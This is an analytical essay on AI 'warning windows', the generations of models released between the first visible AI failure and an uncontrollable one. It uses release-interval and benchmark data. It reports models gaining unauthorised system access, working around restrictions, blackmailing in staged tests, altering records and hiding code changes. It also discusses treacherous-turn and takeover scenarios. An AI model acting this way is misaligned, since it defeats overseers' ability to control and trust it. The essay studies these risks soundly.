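# How many AI model generations fit between the first visible failure and danger

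## Warning windows and model generations

AI companies improve their products by training new models, the programs behind ChatGPT and Claude, for example. A new model can take months to make but reaches the public on a single day, so the ability of publicly available AI rises in steps. For people who worry that a future AI could escape human control, this raises the question of how many new models will arrive between the first misbehavior that outsiders can see and a model that nobody could stop if it misbehaved.

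Visible misbehaviour has already happened. In July 2026 Anthropic, the company behind Claude, disclosed that some of its most powerful models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Axios reported in *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. In October Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder cases, such as Claude working around restrictions to reach data on real websites. The company judged the impact of these cases minimal. By the time people had noticed, studied and written up the July and October failures, Anthropic already had newer models.

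### The window and its steps

The *warning window* is the interval between the level of AI capability at which failures become visible and the higher level at which people could no longer contain those failures. One can measure it in time, as the months between reaching the two levels, or in capability, as the distance between them on some scale of ability.

The window opens with a *visible failure*, meaning misbehaviour by an AI that people outside its training team can observe and recognise. An episode that sits unread in a company's logs does not qualify. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed an incident from January of that year, which its staff had found only after searching test records that an earlier scan had missed. The public could therefore learn of the model's misbehaviour only about eight months after it happened.

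The window closes at the *danger level*, the capability at which people could no longer stop a misbehaving AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, uses the related phrase "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. Based on evidence published before December 2025, the report judged that the systems of that time lacked the capabilities for such scenarios. An AI could reach the danger level and still behave well. The level also depends on the defences an AI would face. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith points out that the success of an AI's bid for power depends on both its own capability and the strength of the opposition, and that future defences may be much better than present ones. Counting the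 model generations in the window requires taking the levels at which it opens and closes as given, although both are uncertain.

A *generation* is a new model that is clearly more capable than its developer's previous best. The *release interval* is the time between one generation and the next, and the *step size* is the capability that one generation adds, on a stated scale. People can disagree about what is "clearly" more capable, so any count must come with the rule used to make it. Product names are a poor guide. Anthropic's September account mentions Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7, Mythos Preview, Mythos 5, Fable 5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, and you can't tell from the names alone which of these improved on the company's previous best and which filled out its product range. The account also mentions an internal research model roughly as capable as Mythos 5, which does not add a generation if Mythos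 5 is already counted.

The number of model generations that fit in a warning window depends on the window's width relative to the size of the steps between generations, so even a wide window can hold none if a single step is large enough to cross it.

### Why people count generations as well as months

The length of a warning window in months matters because researchers need time to diagnose a failure, other developers need time to hear of it, and governments need time to decide whether to act. Carlsmith prefers early warnings because the evidence has little time to affect research and policy if highly capable systems follow soon after the first serious warning. He allows that some decisions, such as recalling a product, can be quick. A long window also does not guarantee a good response. He compares this to climate change, which is still unsolved even though the first calculations of the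 greenhouse effect date from 1896.

Each model generation is a trial. It gives people one chance to see how AI fails at a higher level of capability and one chance to test whether the correction for an earlier failure works. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has built much of its public approach to safety on this idea. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* proposed deploying successively more powerful systems and learning from each in a "tight feedback loop". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly human ability across most kinds of intellectual work.) A later statement, *How we think about safety and alignment*, says that the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one.

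Anthropic, for example, tested a correction after its security incidents by running two newer models through a simulated copy of the situation in which Mythos 5 had misbehaved. Both took harmful actions much less often than Mythos 5, though still at rates the company called concerning. Anthropic could not find a single root cause for the original behaviour, and it tentatively credits the improvement to changes in its training environments.

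New models and new tests also reveal failures that nobody was looking for. Researchers found that leading models resorted to blackmail in staged scenarios, and Anthropic later reported substantial progress against that behaviour. A subsequent post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog described four more kinds of failure, with examples including one AI agent altering records and another hiding a code change.

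A developer can test a correction on the model that failed, but the test shows only whether it works at that level of capability. In Carlsmith's example, a system whose trainers penalise it for lying may learn to avoid only the lies they would detect. He adds that a parent who can see through a child's lies may still be helpless against an adult much cleverer than the parent. Only tests on a more capable model can show whether the correction still works at a higher level of capability, and OpenAI concedes that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

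Measuring a warning window in generations can lead to a different conclusion than measuring it in months. Suppose researchers need six months to understand a failure and build a correction into training. If the developer releases one generation a year, the next one can include the correction. If it releases one every two months, at least two generations arrive before the correction exists. Shorter release intervals therefore let people observe the problem in more models, but leave them less time to act on each observation.

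### How capability comes to arrive in steps

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how developers make a general-purpose model. They first collect and filter very large amounts of text, images and other data. In *pre-training*, the model then acquires broad knowledge by learning patterns in billions or trillions of examples. This takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which still needs to be refined for use.

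This shaping is called *post-training*. Developers train the base model further on chosen examples and apply *reinforcement learning*, a method that rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. They typically alternate between training and testing until the model meets their specifications. The tests can cover safety as well as skill. Finally, they connect the model to a product, perhaps with filters, web access and other tools, and release it.

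The public keeps using the old model during this work and receives months of improvements at once on release day, so progress looks like a sudden jump. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but developers don't have to do that for every release. According to the report, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power at the time of use. A developer can therefore produce a clearly better model from a base model it already has.

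Capability also changes between releases. During a training run, developers save copies of the model, called *checkpoints*, and can test each one before training ends. OpenAI runs its evaluations throughout training. Checkpoints can also misbehave. The January incident that Anthropic disclosed in September involved an early checkpoint of Opus 4.6. After release, developers keep updating a model through further training and connect it to databases of recent facts. A model can also become more useful without retraining when programmers improve its *scaffolding*, the software that lets it plan, remember and use tools.

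Progress therefore looks smoother from inside a company than from outside. Staff who work with checkpoints and internal models see many small improvements, while customers see them all at once in a new release. Outsiders can't easily tell how large this difference is, because they know little about companies' unreleased internal models.

If a checkpoint's capability lies inside the warning window, its developer may catch a failure that no public model would reveal, but only if it tests the checkpoint. Any misbehaviour the tests find becomes a visible failure only when people outside the training team learn of it.

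### Discrete releases, discrete training runs and jumps in capability

People arguing over whether AI progress is "continuous" often conflate three claims: that releases are discrete, that training runs are discrete, and that capability increases in jumps.

Model releases are discrete, but their dates reflect decisions about publication that may have little to do with steps in the technology. OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator, in 2019 but at first withheld it because of concerns about malicious use. It then released the model incrementally and shared lessons at each stage, according to its former policy lead Miles Brundage (Fortune, 2025). The public saw a series of releases of something the company had already built. A company can also train several successive models privately and publish only the last.

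Training runs are discrete because a developer chooses a budget and a method for each one, then starts and stops it. If the next run has a far larger budget, its finished model may differ greatly from the previous one. But the new model passed through intermediate stages during training, and its checkpoints preserve some of them.

A stronger claim is that capability jumps, meaning that it rises abruptly while its inputs, such as computing power, data and research effort, rise smoothly. A tester who examined every checkpoint might then find one harmless and the next one dangerous. Carlsmith calls the transition from a lower level of capability to a much riskier one "discontinuous" if it happens much faster than an extrapolation from history would have predicted. He distinguishes this from a transition that is merely fast, since very fast progress can still follow the earlier trend.

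Public releases can skip the warning window even when capability grows steadily. Suppose a company's best internal model gains one point a week on some scale, and the company releases its best model every 20 weeks. The public sees models that score 40, 60 and 80. If failures become visible at 43 points and uncontainable at 58, no released model falls inside the window, though the company has models inside it for 15 weeks. It is disputed whether a real generation could add enough capability to cross the whole window, but doing so would not require a sudden leap in the underlying technology.

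OpenAI wrote in its 2025 statement that it used to expect AGI to arrive at a discontinuous moment, but now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. In *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that calls for a halt to work on more powerful general AI, asks what OpenAI means by "continuous". The question is fair, because the phrase "a series of systems" implies that there will be several systems but doesn't indicate how far apart they will be.

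### Warning shots and the expectation of none

Writers on AI risk often call an early, survivable failure a *warning shot*, but they disagree on what the term covers. Carlsmith applies it to attempts by comparatively weak AI systems to gain power in unintended ways, which people see and correct. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, in *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios* (2020), defined it as an event that makes a substantial fraction of governments, AI researchers and other relevant actors much more worried about existential risk. Kokotajlo later required that the event change the minds of more than half of those who had been sceptical.

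The entry on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, defines a warning shot more strictly, as a global catastrophe that indirectly lowers existential risk by making people more concerned about future catastrophes. It uses "warning sign" for any event that raises concern, which could include a very persuasive book. A "fire alarm" is a warning sign that makes it common knowledge that a technology poses an existential risk.

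*The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* argues that defining a warning shot by its effect is circular, because the event that will convince people of the risk is whichever event convinces them. Nobody can then say beforehand what would count. Misbehaviour counts as a visible failure if outsiders can observe and recognise it, even if it changes no one's mind. Anthropic's incidents of 2026 were visible failures but plainly not warning shots in the EA Forum's sense.

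An older view in AI safety was that no warning would come. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well while it is weak or under test and acts against people once it can succeed. In 2020, Kokotajlo argued that there was only a "very narrow range" between an AI too stupid to do frightening damage and one too smart to fail at a takeover. He thought systems within that range would probably realise they were in it and wait. He gave a probability of roughly 5% to a scenario in which such a system attempts a takeover anyway, gets part of the way and fails. In a footnote, Carlsmith raises the related possibility that an AI needs much the same understanding to see the benefits of power as to avoid getting caught. The period of open misbehaviour could then be very short or absent, even if capability grows gradually.

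More recent writing tends to treat partial warnings as likely. The writer of an earlier reply to Kokotajlo's post expected AI employees to embezzle funds, AI assistants to threaten users and AI soldiers to desert, with occasional high-profile disasters. The writer gave only a 10–20% chance that AI systems would be so uniform in their aims that a failed takeover would be the only frightening event anyone saw. The uneven abilities of current models lend some support to the expectation of partial warnings, since a system that excels at hard problems but fails at simple ones may attempt something harmful and visibly fail. Frequent replacement also makes such warnings more likely, because waiting is a poor strategy for a model that its developer will soon retire.

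The same reply suggests that developers may gradually eliminate the clumsy failures and be left with only the patient, treacherous ones. Any warning would then depend on how far people were willing to generalise from the failures they had already seen. The most convincing evidence might also come last. In *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction*, Peter Barnett suggests that catching a model copying its own weights (the numbers that make up the model) out of its developer's control would be an adequate warning, but adds that a model able to do this might already have caused a catastrophe by other means. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that building superhuman AI with present methods would kill everyone, but they do not claim to know which expectation about warnings is right. *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds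 It, Everyone Dies*, says that the world is unprepared to take full advantage of a warning if one comes.

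## How far apart new models are released

Estimates of the time between model releases range from about four days to almost three years, depending on which releases one counts. Each of the four common counting rules includes some models from which outsiders learn little about the next level of capability, or leaves out some from which they learn a lot.

### Whole version numbers

The simplest rule is to count only whole-number versions of one model family. OpenAI published GPT-3 on 28 May 2020 and began giving outside developers access to it in June. GPT-4 followed on 14 March 2023 and GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. These releases were about 33, 29 and 13 months apart.

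OpenAI presents these as generations. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) quotes the company's president, Greg Brockman, calling Astra a "generational leap", and the title of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page includes the phrase "a new generation of intelligence". Anthropic has recently released new whole-number versions at a similar pace. Claude Opus 4 came out in May 2025, and Claude Fable 5, which the company calls its fifth model generation, came out in June 2026.

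But counting only whole-number versions leaves out most of what happens between them. In the 13 months from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, five other OpenAI models (GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro) each set a new record on Epoch AI's index of general capability. OpenAI had also released improved models between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) found that GPT-5 was a major leap over GPT-4 but disappointed some users, who compared it with the models just before it. Epoch AI attributes the disappointment to more frequent releases.

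Release dates are also inexact, because a company may announce a model, or release it to some customers, before its general release. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited Astra to businesses at first so that they could address vulnerabilities. OpenAI announced an earlier model, o3, on 20 December 2024 but did not release it until 16 April 2025. A four-month difference matters little when the intervals between models are 29 months long, but it can make a count in weeks unreliable.

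### One developer's flagships

A second rule is to follow one developer's main product. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May 2026, according to its *Release notes* (2026), followed by Opus 5 on 24 July, 57 days later, and Opus 5.5 on 22 September, 60 days after that. The testing firm Artificial Analysis reported in November 2026 that Gemini 4 Neon was Google DeepMind's fourth model in seven weeks, or roughly one every two weeks.

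This rule catches improvements that whole numbers miss, but it also counts models that do not raise their developer's highest level, such as Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, which describes its tests, states that the model is not more capable overall than Fable 5, which was already six weeks old. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, it came close to Fable 5 at half the cost to customers. Opus 5 was Anthropic's fourth Claude 5 release in less than two months, and Axios' *Anthropic releases new model, Opus 5* (2026) took it as a sign that companies had moved from blockbuster launches to rapid improvements in capability, cost and speed.

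Fable, rather than Opus, was Anthropic's top publicly available line that summer. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June, it said the model was more capable than any it had made generally available before. Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September, and Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) list Fable 5.2 under 9 November. The intervals are 84 and 69 days, somewhat longer than those between Opus models. Anthropic also sells the same capabilities to verified organisations under the name Mythos, so counting both names would count each generation twice.

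### Changes of leader

A third rule ignores product names and counts a model only if it outperforms every earlier model from any developer. News reports often put the gap between such models at seven weeks. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, for example, reports that models since early 2024 have typically held the lead for about seven weeks.

The figure comes from Epoch AI, which combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI counted how many days each top-scoring model led before another passed it. GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it on 29 February 2024. The next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days. Seventeen models led between GPT-4 and June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks. The same calculation on Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026 gives 48 days, also about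 seven weeks.

However, this median is based on a generous rule, because Epoch AI counts any increase as a change of leader, even one well within the margin of error. Epoch AI says several leads would be moderately longer if only statistically significant changes counted. The index also shifts as Epoch AI adds new models and benchmarks. In its earlier analysis, GPT-5.5 Pro led Fable 5 by 161.29 points to 161.00. In the September data, Fable 5 leads by 162.48 to 161.71, which adds a change of leader to the index although neither model had changed.

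Other indices have different leaders. Opus 4.8 never led the ECI, but *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward* reports that it topped another prominent ranking for about a week before Fable 5 overtook it. The Decoder's headline quotes Anthropic's own description of the model: *Anthropic ships Claude Opus 4.8 as a "modest but tangible improvement"*. A count of leaders can therefore include a model that its developer presents as a small upgrade.

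A stricter rule counts a model only if it beats the last counted model by at least three ECI points. Under this rule, Epoch AI's September data contain eight new leaders since GPT-4 instead of 17, and the median interval between them rises to 12 weeks. The threshold is arbitrary, and small differences near it can change which models count. GPT-5 misses it by 0.06 points, so the next model counted is GPT-5 Pro, released two months later.

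### All major releases

The broadest count includes every major model from every large developer. Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026), a machine-compiled analysis of a public release tracker, found that ten developers together released a model every 17.4 days in 2023, every 6.6 days in 2024 and every 4.3 days in 2025. They released another 55 in the first seven months of 2026, about one every four days.

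凤凰网's *平均6天一个新旗舰* ("A new flagship every six days on average", 2026), a Chinese news article, used a narrower list. It counted eight flagships from Anthropic and six from OpenAI between the start of 2026 and 22 September, an average of one every 19 days. Adding at least 28 from ten Chinese developers brought the average down to about six days. The article's dates for the three Opus models match Anthropic's own, but its totals depend on a judgment about which models are flagships.

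These counts greatly overstate how often the best available model improves. Epoch AI's September data list 20 models released after Fable 5, between 12 June and 13 August 2026, and none of them took the lead. Keenable's annual total rose from 55 releases in 2024 to 84 in 2025, but the number of new ECI leaders rose only from six to seven. Four more models took the lead between January and mid-August 2026, which is about the same annual rate.

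### Which releases count for a warning

A new model shows people a new level of capability only if it is substantially more capable than earlier models, so cheaper and smaller variants don't count. OpenAI released two cheaper GPT-6 models on 22 September 2026, the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5 (Riley, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI counters*). Anthropic then released Sonnet 5.5, a faster, lower-cost complement to Opus 5.5, on 28 September and Haiku 5.5, a small model for high-volume work, on 7 October. These four models add to the number of releases, but they are a poor guide to how a more capable model would fail.

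Variants can still provide some warning. A cheap model may attract more users, who will see more of its failures, and a model that is weaker overall may be stronger at particular tasks. For example, Opus 5 beat Fable 5 at operating a computer but trailed Mythos 5 at turning software vulnerabilities into working attacks. Users of Opus 5 could therefore discover a new failure in computer use but learn little about the dangers of more capable hacking.

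Here, a model counts as a new generation when it is clearly better than its developer's previous best. This is the most suitable rule for a warning window, but applying it takes judgement. Anthropic released nine models between 28 May and 9 November 2026, not counting the Mythos versions. Starting from Fable 5, the clearest candidates for new generations are Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, which gives an average interval of about 77 days.

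Opus 5.5 is harder to classify. Anthropic called it its most powerful model to date, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), but Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says only that it performs at the level of Fable 5.1 on most work. The test results in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* favour the stronger claim. Opus 5.5 is ahead of Fable 5.1 or its Mythos counterpart on every listed test except one measure of knowledge work, where they are nearly level. Counting Opus 5.5 as a generation shortens the average interval by a third, from 77 days to 51.

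| Counting rule | Models counted | Release interval |
|---|---|---|
| Whole version numbers | GPT-3, GPT-4, GPT-5, GPT-6 Astra | 33, 29 and 13 months |
| One developer's flagships | Claude Opus 4.8, 5 and 5.5 | 57 and 60 days |
| One developer's flagships | Google's four models in autumn 2026 | About 2 weeks |
| New overall leader, any gain | 17 models after GPT-4 | Median of about 7 weeks |
| New overall leader, gain of at least 3 ECI points | 8 models after GPT-4 | Median of 12 weeks |
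| All major releases by ten developers | 84 models in 2025 | Average of 4.3 days |
| One developer's new best model | Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | Average of 77 days |
| The same, counting Opus 5.5 | Fable 5, 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 | Average of 51 days |

Substantial improvements arrive about every few months, the lower end of the "few months to a year" that people often assume, although Anthropic's recent intervals may be slightly shorter. A year is too long for anything except whole version numbers. Someone who plans for one generation a year would see four to seven at the pace of the last three rows that count substantial gains (the stricter leader count and the two versions of Anthropic's record).

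These are intervals between public releases. They leave out the time a developer spends using a model internally before releasing it, and they do not measure how much capability each release adds.

### Why releases have become more frequent

Developers don't have to train every release from scratch, and they face more competition than they used to. The Decoder's article on GPT-4 points out that the model stayed on top for a year partly because rivals needed time to catch up, and that no developer can now hold a comparable lead.

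AI also does a growing share of the work of building new models. Citing a report by Anthropic, 凤凰网 says that Claude could independently lead 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. At OpenAI, AI agents were working 3.1 times as many eight-hour days as the human researchers by mid-August. These figures make faster development plausible, but they don't measure how much of the change in release dates is due to AI. The average time between Anthropic's flagship releases fell from 46 days in the first half of 2026 to 26 days in the second, according to the 凤凰网 article, but part of that fall reflects a wider range of products.

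Some companies release models much more often than others. SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) tested a suggestion by the academic Ethan Mollick that releases were speeding up at Anthropic and OpenAI but nowhere else. It counted flagship models and major upgrades over the four quarters to June 2026 and found six at Anthropic, five at OpenAI, four at Google, two at DeepSeek and none at Meta. Anthropic's annual rate had roughly tripled since 2023 and OpenAI's had more than doubled. AI-assisted research could produce this pattern, but so could more money, better management or a decision to release more often, according to the analysis.

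Some figures in the SwiftAlerts analysis need correcting or are out of date. It lists no frontier release from Meta after Llama 4 in April 2025, but Epoch AI's data include Meta's Muse Spark, released in April 2026, and updates to it in July and August. Muse Spark was about six ECI points behind the leading model when it came out, so SwiftAlerts may have had grounds not to count it as a frontier model, though it was plainly Meta's new flagship. The analysis also predates Google's burst of releases in the autumn. Epoch AI's data also show that xAI released Grok 4.6 five weeks after Grok 4.5, while DeepSeek took 16 weeks to replace V4 Pro with an updated version.

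The industry-wide average gap between releases can therefore mislead about a particular warning window. If one developer is far ahead, outsiders next see a higher level of capability when that developer releases its next generation, however many models its rivals release in the meantime. If several developers are close together, their releases can be staggered, so outsiders may see a new level sooner than any single company's schedule would suggest.

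## How much capability one generation adds

Over any period, the average capability gain per generation equals the rate of progress multiplied by the average time between releases. If a developer's models improve by 12 points a year on some scale and it releases a generation every three months, each generation adds three points on average. If it switches to monthly releases and its models still improve by 12 points a year, each generation adds only one point on average.

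The rate has risen, however. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, a new model took the lead four times between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, once every 116 days on average, and each new leader added about one point. The 12 leaders that followed OpenAI's o1-mini of September 2024 came 53 days apart on average and added 2.2 points each. New leaders arrived about twice as often, and each still added about twice as much, because progress accelerated more than releases did.

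### Single steps on the Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI scales the index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, which makes one point a twentieth of the gap between them. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first *reasoning models*, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The best models without this ability, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, improved by only 6 points a year. Recent generations of Anthropic's Fable line have come 77 days apart on average. At that interval, one generation adds about 3 points on the faster trend and 1.3 on the slower one.

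Subtracting each record score from the next gives the individual steps.

| New leader | Release date | Days since previous leader | ECI points added |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 84 | 6.6 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 96 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 104 | 2.0 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 16 | 2.4 |
| o3-pro | June 2025 | 55 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 58 | 2.5 |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 61 | 0.3 |
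| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 42 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 23 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | 56 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 28 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 49 | 3.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 47 | 0.8 |

These scores date from 1 September 2026. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra now top the index, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

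The median step in the table is 2.3 points, which is small compared with the uncertainty in the scores. For example, Epoch AI's 90% interval for Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8. Only o1-mini and o1 have intervals entirely above the previous leader's. The exact size of most steps is therefore uncertain, though overlapping intervals don't prove that two models are equally capable.

The rise in the top score when the lead changes hands also understates how much one developer's generation adds, because a company can take the lead by narrowly beating a rival. Fable 5 barely passed GPT-5.5 Pro but beat Anthropic's previous best, Opus 4.8, by 4.8 points. Between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and Fable 5, Anthropic raised its best score 11 times, by an average of 3.3 points. The smallest gain was just under one point (Opus 4.7) and the largest was 7.5 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet). The gains are far larger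 if only whole version numbers count as generations. GPT-5, for example, scored 24 points more than GPT-4.

A step between two public models includes any capability the developer had been holding back. Fable 5 gained nearly five points over Opus 4.8 and came out only 12 days later, but those dates don't show how long the gain took, because Anthropic had already published test results for a more capable model, Mythos Preview, in April.

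### Steps on METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses a more intuitive unit, the time a task takes a skilled professional. It pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and defines each task's length as the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts. METR then runs a model six times on each task and fits a logistic curve that relates the model's chance of success to task length. The *time horizon* is the length at which the curve passes through 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this measures the difficulty of the tasks rather than how long the AI works, and that an AI usually finishes the tasks it can do several times faster than a person.

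Progress on this scale is roughly exponential, so it makes sense to measure the step from one model to the next in doublings. If the first model has a time horizon of h₁ and the next has h₂, the step is log₂(h₂/h₁) doublings. In version 1.1 of its test, METR found that the time horizon of leading models had doubled every 131 days since 2023, with a confidence interval of 107 to 161 days. Dividing the number of days between two releases by 131 gives the expected number of doublings.

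| Release interval | Expected ECI points | Expected doublings | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 days (median between overall leaders) | 1.8 | 0.4 | 1.3 times |
| 77 days (average from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2) | 3.0 | 0.6 | 1.5 times |
| 1 year | 14 | 2.8 | 7 times |
| 13 months (GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra) | 15 | 3.0 | 8 times |

Several steps between models come close to these predictions. The time horizon rose from 121 minutes for o3 to 214 minutes for GPT-5, or 0.8 doublings in 113 days, where the trend predicts 0.9. It rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 101 minutes for Claude Opus 4, or about 0.8 doublings, where the trend predicts 0.7.

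The step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was much larger. METR put Opus 4.5 at 5 hours 20 minutes and initially put Opus 4.6, released ten weeks later, at about 14.5 hours. That is 1.4 doublings, compared with the less than 0.6 predicted from the trend. In March 2026 METR corrected a statistical mistake in its calculations, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the revised figure for Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours. This reduces the step to roughly 1.2 doublings, still about twice the prediction. The step was also larger than predicted on the ECI, where Opus 4.6 scored 5.0 points more than Opus 4.5, compared with a predicted gain of 2.8.

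In January, Cotra, who works at METR, forecast that the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. By early March she thought her software engineering forecasts were much too conservative. A single large increase had closed half the gap to her year-end figure in a few weeks.

### Error bars and a shortage of hard tasks

METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Even if the estimate for Opus 4.5 were exact, the step between the two models could be anywhere from zero to 3.6 doublings. The interval for Opus 4.5 is also wide, at 2.8 to 12 hours.

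The intervals are this wide because the best models now complete most of METR's tasks. A test can locate a model's limit only if the model fails often enough near that limit. Version 1.1 has 228 tasks, but only 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. In May 2026, when it added an early version of Mythos Preview, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

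Changing the tasks can also move a model's score by as much as a new generation would. When METR replaced version 1.0 of its test with version 1.1, its time-horizon estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes. That is 0.6 doublings, as much as the trend predicts between models released 77 days apart. Steps between models are therefore comparable only if both models were tested on the same version.

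The average rate is much more certain than any single measurement. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the results while allowing for errors in the human completion times, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people could make each model's time horizon 2.3 times too high or too low. But it would multiply every time horizon by the same factor, so the number of doublings between models would not change. METR may also have given the harder tasks to stronger people, which might affect the trend and which ErnestScribbler could not test.

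Doubling the time horizon may also represent more progress at some task lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the 228 tasks with a flexible curve instead of assuming, as METR did, that difficulty rises in proportion to the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models made the easier increase roughly between GPT-4, with a horizon of under 4 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a horizon of an hour. Doublings from that period exaggerate how much each generation improved, so they are a poor guide to how hard later ones will be.

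METR released a harder test in November 2026, with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, describe progress as rapid and increasingly hard to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker where success depends on judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful.

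### Benchmark steps and real work

A large gain on a benchmark may be a smaller gain in practice. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons estimated from ECI scores with data OpenAI and Google published about work inside their companies. For the same models at 80% reliability, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal time horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolating METR's chart would predict. Hong reports a similar shortfall. Epoch AI gave six models, including the two leaders on its index, real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees.

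An AI would have to act in the real world to escape human control, so if real-world ability grows more slowly than benchmark scores, a given gain on the ECI covers less of the warning window than it appears to. The gap between benchmark gains and real-world gains probably differs between skills. For example, it is easy to check whether an AI has broken into a computer system, so training can improve that skill directly, much as it improves benchmark scores. Gains in hacking may therefore carry over to the real world better than gains in choosing a research direction.

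### Did progress accelerate?

How much capability future generations add depends on whether the faster progress since 2024 reflects a one-time change or a continuing acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this on four measures of capability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a mathematics index that Epoch AI built from several existing tests, and a measure based on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems for which models must write working code.

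Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. The simplest was a single straight line, representing steady progress. Another used two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, which allowed both a sudden jump and a change of slope. A third was a line that could bend once, at whatever point best fitted the data. The remaining five (a line with a logarithmic term, a quadratic, a power law, an exponential and a hyperbola) all allowed progress to keep accelerating. The hyperbola is the most extreme, since it reaches infinity at a finite date.

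A flexible curve can fit past data well and still predict badly. Epoch AI therefore fitted each curve to the early data only, used it to predict later scores, then added one more data point and repeated. It judged the curves mainly by their errors over the six months after the last data point used in each fit.

Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. The two separate lines performed best across these three measures, showing a one-off jump when reasoning models arrived and then a trend two to three times as steep as before. On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best. Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on WeirdML's conditions, which allow only five attempts and no outside tools. It also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, too few to detect a change reliably.

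Several of the continuously accelerating curves predicted individual measures almost as well as the two lines did, so the study doesn't establish which is right. If the two lines are right, steps grew in 2024 and will stay about the same size as long as release intervals do. If one of the accelerating curves is right, steps will keep growing unless developers shorten their release intervals to match. The evidence also comes mostly from programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers.

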